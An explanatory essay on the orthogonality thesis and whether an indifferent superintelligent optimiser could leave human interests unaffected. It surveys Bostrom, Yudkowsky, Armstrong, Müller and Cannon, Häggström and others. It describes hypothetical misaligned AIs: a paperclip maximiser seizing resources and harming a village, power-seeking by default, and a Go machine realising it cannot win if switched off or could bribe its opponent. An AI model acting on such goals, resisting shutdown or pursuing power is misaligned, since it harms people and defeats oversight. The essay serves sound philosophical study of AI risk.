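# The orthogonality thesis and whether a powerful optimiser can be neutral toward human interests

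## What would it mean for an optimiser's goals to be independent of human interests?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. "Orthogonal" is the mathematical term for directions at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a position along one axis does not determine the position along the other. The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because, if it is true, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be kind merely because it is intelligent. The thesis alone also does not support the more comforting idea that a machine absorbed in some alien project would have no effect on people.

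### Optimisers, goals and paperclips

An optimiser is a system that searches for actions which bring about outcomes ranking high by some standard. A chess program does this when it looks through possible moves for one that leads to a win, and a person does it when planning a holiday on a fixed budget. Theorists usually write the standard down as a utility function: a rule, U, that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An idealised optimiser compares the policies open to it (a policy, π, is a complete plan of what to do in each situation that might arise) and follows the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of U over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

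π* = arg max over π of E[ U(outcome) | π ]

No real system does this calculation in full. The formula is useful because it separates what U rewards from how well the system finds high-scoring policies.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. For someone who saves money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal and travel is perhaps a final one. Only final goals appear in U. Instrumental goals come out of the search, and agents with very different final goals may end up sharing some of them, a claim called instrumental convergence.

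The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Its well-meaning programmers have made a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In the encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon credit the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since explained that he meant a different mistake. In his version, people give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. This difference does not matter for the present question. U counts paperclips, and nothing else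 in the world raises or lowers the score.

### The thesis and its qualifications

Most later writers quote or adapt the formulation in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. Wisdom and moral insight do not count towards it. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday, and who would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still plan flawlessly and so be highly intelligent in the sense that the thesis needs.

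Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to defend. Someone can accept the thesis and still believe that a fully rational agent must have decent goals, because it doesn't cover full rationality. Bostrom chose this definition because a system that falls short of some philosophical standard of reason may still be very powerful, and its skill at finding means to ends is what affects what it will do.

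In the orthogonality thesis, "more or less" allows for weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build one. He thinks calculating the decimals of pi is probably an easier goal to build in than human welfare.

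Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* splits the claim into a weak and a strong form. Suppose an alien offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each policy would yield and searching for a policy with a high estimate. According to weak orthogonality, since a mind can work out these answers, the possible designs include an arbitrarily intelligent agent that makes paperclips without pay, as its final goal. Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, and that its existence involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal.

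A thought experiment can test the strong form. Suppose an alien offers to pay a person, or a superintelligent version of that person, to make paperclips. An agent with paperclips as its final goal should be able to make them at least as well. The strong form would be false if the agent had to be too unintelligent to notice that paperclips are pointless, because the paid paperclip maker would not have that limitation. If it were especially hard for an agent to keep paperclips as its goal, or to build successors that share it, Yudkowsky would count that against the thesis and not as part of the ordinary difficulty of making paperclips.

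The orthogonality thesis excludes logically impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. For the remaining goals, the thesis is that at least one possible agent could pursue each of them, so a design that can't pursue some goals does not refute it. Yudkowsky's example of such a design is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that its designers can set up only to pursue functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal.

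In the discussion attached to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky put a figure on "arbitrarily intelligent". He would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with equal resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in this claim, though he would have said "very likely" if the bar were 50% efficiency. He added that if the thesis fails, he thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that an agent can't pursue so efficiently. A failure of orthogonality might therefore not be the good news that people tend to assume.

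Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal does not tell us what engineers will build. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, finds the claim's main ambiguity in the words "could in principle". An agent may exist, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing of intelligence and goal, even if some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible, and disputes only that training, competition and self-modification would leave a powerful system with such a narrow goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises defenders of orthogonality for arguing against the claim that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals, because refuting it leaves weaker objections unanswered.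 Most of the remaining disagreement is about how likely such agents are, since few people in this debate still dispute that they are possible.

### Three claims that "independent" can cover

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, restated the thesis as the claim that an artificial agent's intelligence and its final goals are "independent of each other". Both are properties of the agent, and the claim does not mention people. But a reader who hears that an AI's goals are independent may take this to mean independent of *us*. The word "independent" can express at least three different claims.

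One sense in which an optimiser's goals could be independent of human interests is that its intelligence does not determine its goals. This is the orthogonality thesis. It is a claim about all possible agents, and its truth does not depend on what any particular machine is like.

An optimiser's goal can also be independent of human interests in the sense that its utility function gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. Such an agent is indifferent. A paperclip maximiser is indifferent because its utility function assigns the same number to any two outcomes with equally many paperclips, even if people flourish in one and are extinct in the other. A malicious agent is not indifferent, because its utility function gives people's welfare a negative weight. Orthogonality does not imply that an agent is indifferent. As Yudkowsky points out, the space of possible designs that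 includes paperclip maximisers also includes AIs that are nice.

The remaining claim, that pursuing the goal leaves people unaffected, is about the world after the agent has acted. An agent is neutral in effect if it leaves people neither better nor worse off than some stated baseline, such as how they would have fared if nobody had switched it on. To tell whether this holds, one has to know what the agent can do and what people depend on, as well as U.

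An optimiser can be indifferent to people without being neutral in its effects on them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a mill in a river valley. If it leaves the river alone, it will make 1,000,000 paperclips. If it diverts the river to cool a larger furnace, it will make 1,000,001, but the village downstream will lose its water. Its goal counts only paperclips, so it diverts the river. If the extra paperclip came instead from draining a malarial marsh, it would drain the marsh, and the villagers would be healthier. Its goal is the same in both cases and gives the villagers no weight. This doesn't protect them, because the optimiser would spare the village only if something in its goal or circumstances at least offset the gain of one paperclip.

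Bostrom reaches the same result with a goal that seems to have even less to do with people. He warns against assuming that a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would avoid infringing on human interests. Computing takes matter and energy, which people also use. In a list of claims to which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied, Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximiser does not hate anyone, but would make fewer paperclips if it left a person alive instead of using that person's atoms. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imagined AI that has no passion for getting rid of humanity but has a great many strange aims, none of which is best achieved by keeping people alive, happy and free.

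These thought experiments assume an optimiser powerful enough for its preferences to prevail. They support the fairly modest conclusion that indifference to people does not guarantee neutral effects on them. Neutral effects do not require indifference either, since an agent that cares deeply about people but can do nothing for them will also leave them as they were.

### Two optimisers in one world

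A more general argument against expecting neutrality does not depend on the optimiser having a particular goal. People are optimisers too, though imperfect ones. They farm, build, pass laws and plan for their children. A second strong optimiser in the same world will alter some of the conditions that people's plans rely on, such as the price of energy, the use of land or the behaviour of other people, and people will alter the conditions that its plans rely on. The stronger the optimiser, the more of the world it affects. The two would have no net effect on each other only if every change either one made missed everything the other depended on, or if the gains and losses cancelled exactly. That will rarely happen by accident, so each will usually help or hinder the other.

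The argument depends on what each party stands to gain or lose, and assumes nothing about what either cares about. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg says that a person has an interest, or stake, in something when he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. A loving parent has a stake in a child's welfare through caring about the child. Feinberg also describes a person who has a stake in someone else's good without any affection, because he depends on that person's help and would get less of it if the helper's fortunes declined. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser that runs on electricity from a power station with human staff has a stake in the staff turning up for work, though its utility function gives them no weight. The villagers likewise have a stake in the mill's choice of coolant, whether or not they have heard of the mill.

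One can accept the orthogonality thesis, and accept that some machine is perfectly indifferent to human interests, yet deny that its effects on them will be neutral. An indifferent machine can still harm people, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the concern by saying that the machine "doesn't care about us either way", or to infer from any harm it does that it must have been hostile.

The argument depends on the qualifiers "strong", "one world" and "rarely". Two thermostats in different cities are both optimisers of a sort, yet neither affects the other. The argument also leaves open how large the effect is and whether it helps or hinders. Whether it helps depends on how far the outcomes that score high for one party are also good for the other. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* takes a more hopeful view, drawing on the natural world to argue that powerful agents with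 divergent goals mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. But in mutualism each party helps the other, so it fits the argument as well as conflict does.

### Whose interests

Human interests include whatever makes people's lives go better or worse, such as survival, resources and control over their own future. Feinberg distinguishes welfare interests, such as health and enough money, which people need whatever else they want, from ulterior interests, such as raising a family or writing a book. Ulterior interests are in a person's interest only because that person wants them. An optimiser could serve one kind and damage the other, for example by keeping everyone fed and healthy while preventing them from doing most of what they had hoped to do.

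People's interests also conflict. Bostrom mentions the mechanised loom, which made textile production more efficient but threatened to make handloom weavers' skill worthless, so they may have had good reason to oppose it. The same difficulty arises for a machine that is friendly by design. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom asks how a superintelligence should divide its goodwill between different people, and warns that its makers might have it serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. In the valley, the water the village loses may irrigate a farm on the river's new course. The gains and losses might sum to zero, which would make the mill neutral on average even though it affects everyone in the valley.

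## Could an agent of any intelligence have any goal?

For a highly intelligent machine to run the mill in the valley solely to make paperclips, high intelligence must be compatible with such a narrow goal. Weak orthogonality is the claim that it is. The argument for this claim is about which designs are possible, and it begins with an eighteenth-century view of human motivation.

### Belief without desire

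The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A man who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. Bostrom uses this view to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that those beliefs would then give it certain motives. If Hume is right, the second claim is false. A machine could know everything about human welfare and do nothing to promote it because it has no desire to.

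Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom does not rest the thesis on it. He describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from those beliefs. Second, high intelligence might not require those beliefs, so an agent could plan superbly without them. Third, people might be able to build a very capable optimiser with nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and still give it any goal they liked.

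Bostrom does not show that any of these is true. But given these possibilities, an opponent would have to show that some beliefs motivate, that every sufficiently intelligent system would have those beliefs, and that no other desire could outweigh them. Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, make roughly these claims about moral beliefs.

Yudkowsky takes a narrower point from Hume. How many paperclips a plan will produce is a question of fact, and so is which plan will produce the most. An agent can answer both questions without considering whether paperclips are worth having, just as a person can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether to go outside. If the agent acts on the answers, it has made no mistake about the value of human life, because its calculations include no judgement about that value.

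A sceptic may reply that this reasoning proves too much, since there are presumably possible minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody expects any of them to be great engineers. Yudkowsky accepts the comparison for the crudest argument for orthogonality, that the space of possible minds is so vast that it must contain some of every kind. He thinks this argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The comparison fits his argument from facts less well, because a false belief about arithmetic would spoil an agent's predictions, while wanting paperclips need not affect them.

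### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky argues for this point by imagining an alien who pays people to make paperclips. A worker's calculations about how to make the most paperclips do not depend on the pay, so an agent that makes paperclips without being paid could use the same calculations.

*Orthogonality*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, makes a version of this argument using tiny titanium cubes. A person who must sell cubes to feed a family does not quit after noticing that cubes are boring, unless other work would pay as much. An agent that takes whatever actions lead to the most cubes would not quit either, because the dullness of cubes does not affect how many there will be.

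Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cares only about cubes or paperclips could still be a good scientist, because it would study other things when that helped it make more of them. Anyone who can see why a paperclip maker ought to study electromagnetism, he says, has found a better plan for making paperclips. A maximiser at least as intelligent as that person would find the plan too, and would study electromagnetism without being curious about it.

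The argument depends on separating skill at reaching a goal from the reasons for having it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair description of animals and may hold for many machines. But the person whom the alien pays also evolved, and can still make paperclips using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

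The paid worker has to keep caring about the pay, so the example shows only that a mind with ordinary human values can serve a strange goal as a means to something else. We need a further inference to conclude that a mind could be designed to pursue the strange goal only for its own sake and be just as capable. That inference is plausible, but it is open to Christiano's doubts about whether such an agent could think as efficiently as its rivals.

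### From AIXI to physical machines

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong considers idealised agents whose goals are a replaceable part. Because an agent can always be made less intelligent, he needs to show only that *highly* intelligent agents could have more or less any goal.

Armstrong also excludes some goals altogether. Bostrom had already made exceptions for motives too complex for a simple mind and for an urgent desire to be stupid. He had added that, to have a goal, an agent may need to integrate it with the way it makes decisions as well as store it, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Armstrong excludes any goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. He also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like it to be less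 efficient. He keeps some impossible goals that Yudkowsky leaves out because, he argues, an agent can try to disprove a law of logic even though it will fail.

None of these exceptions gives a superintelligence any reason to care about people. If anything, the limit on complexity is more likely to rule out human welfare as a goal than paperclips, because paperclips are easier to describe.

Armstrong's first idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe it as an agent that starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses:

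π* = arg max over π of Σ w(ν) · E[ γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … | ν, π ]

The sum runs over the environments, ν, and the prior weight w(ν) is usually larger for environments that a short program can describe. The terms r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each step counts. The designer's goal enters only through the rewards, so a designer can reward making paperclips or curing patients without changing anything else in the formula.

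Strictly speaking, though, AIXI's final goal is always reward. It would make paperclips only while that was the best way to get reward, so it is more like the paid worker than the true paperclip maximiser. Armstrong's other idealised agent avoids this problem. He imagines a computer of unlimited power, outside the universe, that predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside it. The computer's predictions are equally useful whatever the agent wants.

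Armstrong calls AIXI the best possible agent among those that maximise a reward signal, but Leike and Hutter have since undermined that description. AIXI's prior weights depend on which idealised computer is used to measure program length, and a bad choice can ruin the agent's performance. In one of their constructions, AIXI starts out strongly believing that any departure from some arbitrary policy will lead to zero reward for ever. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects tolerable rewards from it, and never finds out that the belief was false. This weakens AIXI's standing as an ideal, but it doesn't count against orthogonality, because the fault lies in the agent's initial beliefs and can arise whatever the rewards are for.

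No computer could run AIXI exactly, so Armstrong next asks what could exist in the physical world. Suppose an agent with AIXI's impossible resources has some goal, G, and designs a machine to pursue it. The agent would choose the most effective machine that physics allows, so that machine could exist even though its designer could not.

This thought experiment shows at most that each goal has a best possible machine. A sceptic can accept that and still doubt that the best machine for one goal would be as intelligent as the best machine for another. Armstrong's response is to spell out what the sceptic has to believe. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that there is some goal G that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. It would follow that:

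- a designer who had goal G, with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, would fail to produce an efficient machine that shared it;
- a human society that badly wanted such a machine would fail too, even with a million years and vast resources;
- a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G by its own efforts, and nor could any alien society;
- no programme of reinforcement learning, and no evolutionary pressure, could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G.

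Armstrong finds the claim about human societies especially hard to believe. He also says that the items on the list all follow from the original denial, so they show how sweeping it is but add no independent evidence against it. The claim about societies has the same gap as the payment argument, because a society may put enormous effort into G while its members work for wages or out of fear and do not care about G at all.

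### Machines that people could build

Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines that people might build, but do not prove it. For these machines, he tries to prove the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals.

If a machine has a separate utility function, its programmers can replace that function with another. Armstrong does not rely on this, because neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function. He points instead to the range of goals that people have had, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and thinks that anyone able to build a human-level AI could give it a goal that some human being has held. To extend the argument to goals no human has held, he proposes combining programs. Someone with a gun to his head may work hard and cleverly at a task that means nothing to him. Similarly,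 one part of an AI could measure progress towards a goal G and punish the rest of the system when progress was slow. The monitoring part need not be intelligent, and the system as a whole would pursue G with all the skill of the rest.

In the case of superhuman machines, the main argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a given decision would lead to. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask about each action open to it and take the one that best served G, so the pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Someone who thinks no such agent is possible must also think that nobody could build an oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to accept, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it would be strange if it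 lost that ability whenever someone changed its goal.

In *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, Armstrong (2012) had argued more generally that if every superintelligence will inevitably converge on the true morality, its creators cannot prevent this and so cannot control it. His 2013 paper likewise concludes that someone who denies orthogonality must believe that no method anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

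This is awkward for anyone who expects a superintelligence to discover morality and also expects people to remain in charge of it. Armstrong said he knew quite a few such people. A commenter, JGWeissman, pointed out that other believers in convergence would welcome the conclusion, since they want the machine to do what is right whatever its makers intended.

The title of Armstrong's post also overstates his argument. If superintelligent machines could not have some large category of goals, orthogonality would be false, but their makers could still choose freely among the remaining goals. The makers would lose control of the machines' goals altogether only if every superintelligence ended up with the same one. Armstrong distinguishes these possibilities in the 2013 paper and admits that his arguments are weaker against the first.

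In the discussion of the 2012 post, another commenter, Wei Dai, described how orthogonality might fail in practice. In his scenario, attempts to build oracles and general planners fail, and the only workable routes to superintelligence are evolutionary methods, or uploading the smartest humans and letting them modify themselves. Either route might severely limit the resulting goals. Companies have since trained capable general-purpose systems by neither route, which makes this scenario less plausible. His broader point still holds, because a goal that is possible in principle may be unreachable by any method people know how to use. Armstrong conceded in the same discussion that his own argument was not a strong one.

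### From possible to likely

Arepo's 2022 essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), distinguishes three claims. The first is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. The second is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The third is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent an agent is wouldn't help you predict its goals. Arepo complains that people confuse the three, and that the word "orthogonal" encourages this because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated".

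Arepo ran two small polls to find out how common the confusion was. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". In the second poll, which was reworded, 10 of 13 respondents chose options about theoretical possibility, but an early comment had told them that the statistical reading was clearly false.

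The polls had few respondents, and their result reversed when the wording changed, so they show little except that the question is easy to misread. Arepo estimates only that somewhere between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to be about independence. Arepo later added a better piece of evidence, a published paper on preparing for food catastrophes that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary".

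A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose people build many AIs, some modestly intelligent and some very intelligent, and each is either friendly or interested only in paperclips. According to weak orthogonality, all four combinations are possible. That holds whether 99% or 1% of the AIs at each level are friendly. It also holds if 20% of the modestly intelligent AIs and 90% of the very intelligent ones are friendly, in which case high intelligence would be evidence of friendliness.

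Even if intelligence and goals were statistically independent, unfriendly AI would not necessarily be likely. Independence would mean that the share of AIs with friendly goals is the same at every level of intelligence, but that share could be 99% or 1%. Estimating it requires knowing what the builders want and how reliably their methods produce it.

Defenders of the thesis often agree that it doesn't settle which goals an AI will have. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says orthogonality has no bearing on how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another, and Yudkowsky and Soares base their pessimism on that question on a separate argument about training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also draws a limited conclusion from the thesis. Because high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek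 power, its makers should not be *extremely* confident before deployment that it won't.

Nora Belrose, a critic of arguments for AI catastrophe, has called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless, depending on how one reads it. *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* responds with the example of Yudkowsky, who once argued for pressing ahead with superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. Reasoning about orthogonality helped to change his mind. His argument relied on a guarantee of a good outcome, so a claim that a bad one was possible could defeat it, but that claim doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

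### Counting possible goals

People sometimes argue that, because only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have are compatible with human survival, we should expect an AI to have one of the others unless we have a special reason to expect a compatible one. This argument also needs a premise about how probability is distributed over the possible goals, and a reason to think that the way people actually make AIs distributes it similarly.

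*counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates the need for this premise with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so the puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies what to spread it over, and "a goal at random" is incomplete in the same way.

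Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same style of reasoning to a case where the answer is known. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. The number of possible functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and virtually all of these functions give wrong answers to most other sums. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition. Yet such networks do generalise to sums outside their training examples. The training method, gradient descent, adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, and is much more likely to produce some functions than others.

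So counting the possibilities can be a very poor guide to what training produces. But before anyone had run such experiments, it would have been reasonable to take the risk of failure seriously. Success at addition also does not show that training favours goals that are good for people.

A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety*, williawa, objects that the choice of distribution matters less than Bertrand's paradox suggests, because almost any distribution over goals gives friendly ones very little probability unless somebody builds in a lot of specific information. The essay's author replies with an analogy from biology. Most possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce something without legs, but a selection process that reliably produces legs is not especially hard to find.

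Training does build in specific information, since people choose the data and the rewards. The dispute is about whether it is enough information of the right sort. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how people actually train these systems. Williawa, who is much more worried, also thinks that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds.

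## Would a superintelligent agent drop goals that are morally wrong?

Training might leave a machine with a paperclip goal, but perhaps the machine would outgrow it. Some people who grew up accepting slavery thought it over and turned against it, and one might expect a mind that thinks far better than ours to do the same with paperclips. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) reports that people do tend to infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence, and warns that this may distort public understanding of AI safety. A moral realist can turn the expectation into an argument:

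1. There are moral facts, and one of them is that it is wrong to kill people in order to make paperclips.
2. A superintelligence would know these facts.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them, strongly enough to override any goal that conflicts with them.

If all three premises are true, no superintelligence would keep making paperclips if doing so killed people. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls roughly this combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

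### Three disputed premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as people who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Non-cognitivists disagree because they think that someone who calls killing wrong is expressing an attitude rather than reporting a fact. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims purport to report facts, but think that there are no such facts.

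Someone can accept that there are moral facts and still doubt that intelligence is enough to find them. One reason is that our moral beliefs may have evolved because they helped people cooperate and survive, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched the moral truth. Some realists reply that evolution also shaped the abilities people use in abstract physics and mathematics, and nobody dismisses those subjects for that reason. A superintelligence might be free of our evolved biases, but it would still need some way of telling true moral claims from false ones.

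The premise about motivation draws on motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu 2026) defines as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong necessarily has at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and not care at all. A realist who agrees with Hume that beliefs motivate only with the help of a desire would say that the machine's moral beliefs can move it to act only if it already wants to do what is right.

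Internalism is also too weak for the argument, because a machine with a minimal motive against killing could have a much stronger motive to make paperclips. The philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato a view that would be strong enough: anyone who truly sees what is good will pursue it, whatever else they want. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces an overriding motive to do it. Realists reject it because they have to allow for weakness of will.

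Probably only a minority of specialists in metaethics hold even the weaker combination, moral realism and internalism. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share lower. Internalism is harder for most realists to explain, because they take a moral judgement to be a belief and have to show how a belief motivates anyone. Non-cognitivists can explain the motivation easily, because they think a moral judgement expresses a desire or something like one.

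### Irrational without being unintelligent

Bostrom can leave these disputes open, because his thesis is about skill at finding means to ends and not about full rationality.

Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how someone can choose means well and still have an unreasonable goal. No false belief explains his preference. If on Monday he chooses a very painful operation the next day over a much milder one on Wednesday, he knows that the first will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the names of the days are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he will care about the pain as anyone would, and he will probably wish he had chosen Wednesday. But on Monday he chose the right means to what he wanted then. If he became more intelligent, he might keep the preference and get better at moving his pain to Tuesdays.

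A realist can call a paperclip maximiser irrational, as Parfit called this man, but the village downstream from the mill would lose its water whether or not the machine was rational.

But Bostrom's answer relies on a narrow definition of intelligence, and critics have asked whether an agent intelligent only in this sense could be dangerous.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They say this premise concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say this one concerns instrumental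 intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. The case concludes that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on these readings, but argue that the conclusion does not follow from them.

They then ask whether a single sense of "intelligence" could work in both premises. They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They say that a person raised to count grains of sand could come to see the project as pointless and give it up, and ask what would stop a generally intelligent machine from doing the same.

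Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would be a threat. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and endangers nobody, because it evaluates only positions on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They argue that a machine able to realise such things should also be able to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it would be arbitrary to suppose that it could think about the world beyond the board in order to win, but not about whether winning matters most.

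Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since a sufficiently high level of it is what a machine would need to turn the world into paperclips. He answers the complaint about arbitrariness by distinguishing being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that people can, but as an agent becomes more intelligent, it becomes less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

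Müller and Cannon discuss the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, this is false, because the number of wins is one of the things that stay equal, so the killing has zero utility. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well agree that the claim is true and carry on regardless, because it is not trying to bring about pleasure or prevent suffering.

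Häggström says much the same about reflection on goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should aim to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its present goal will usually produce more. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI promising it a huge number of paperclips if it switches, but it would still be switching to get more paperclips.

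This answers the charge that the argument needs two senses of "intelligence". The Go machine is helped to win by realising that it cannot win while switched off, but not by realising that something matters more than Go, so there is a principled difference between the two thoughts. However, the reply depends on the assumption that the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything, including proposals to change that goal. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" here, because anyone who accepts the realist's three premises will deny that a superintelligence could keep such a goal. He has shown that the case for AI risk is consistent, but not that the realist is wrong. He is sceptical of the Tall Order himself, and concludes that the chance that it is true lowers the risk but does not remove it.

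His explanation of why people are more flexible also limits the reply. He suggests that people often don't know their final goals, or may not have any, so they try out one after another. A superintelligence equally unsure of its goals would lack the single clear standard he attributes to the paperclip maximiser.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Dung thinks that arguments like Müller and Cannon's rest on a misunderstanding of the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, which is compatible with intelligence improving moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers yet to the question of what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would normally have no motive to change it. In a short summary of the article, also called *Is Superintelligence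 Necessarily Moral?*, he compares such an agent to a footballer who wants his team to win. Giving up that goal would be bad for the team, since he might then join the other side.

People do sometimes revise their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also suggests that orthogonality may hold for AI but not for people. This second suggestion is easier to defend, and it weakens any inference from how people reflect on their goals to what a machine would do.

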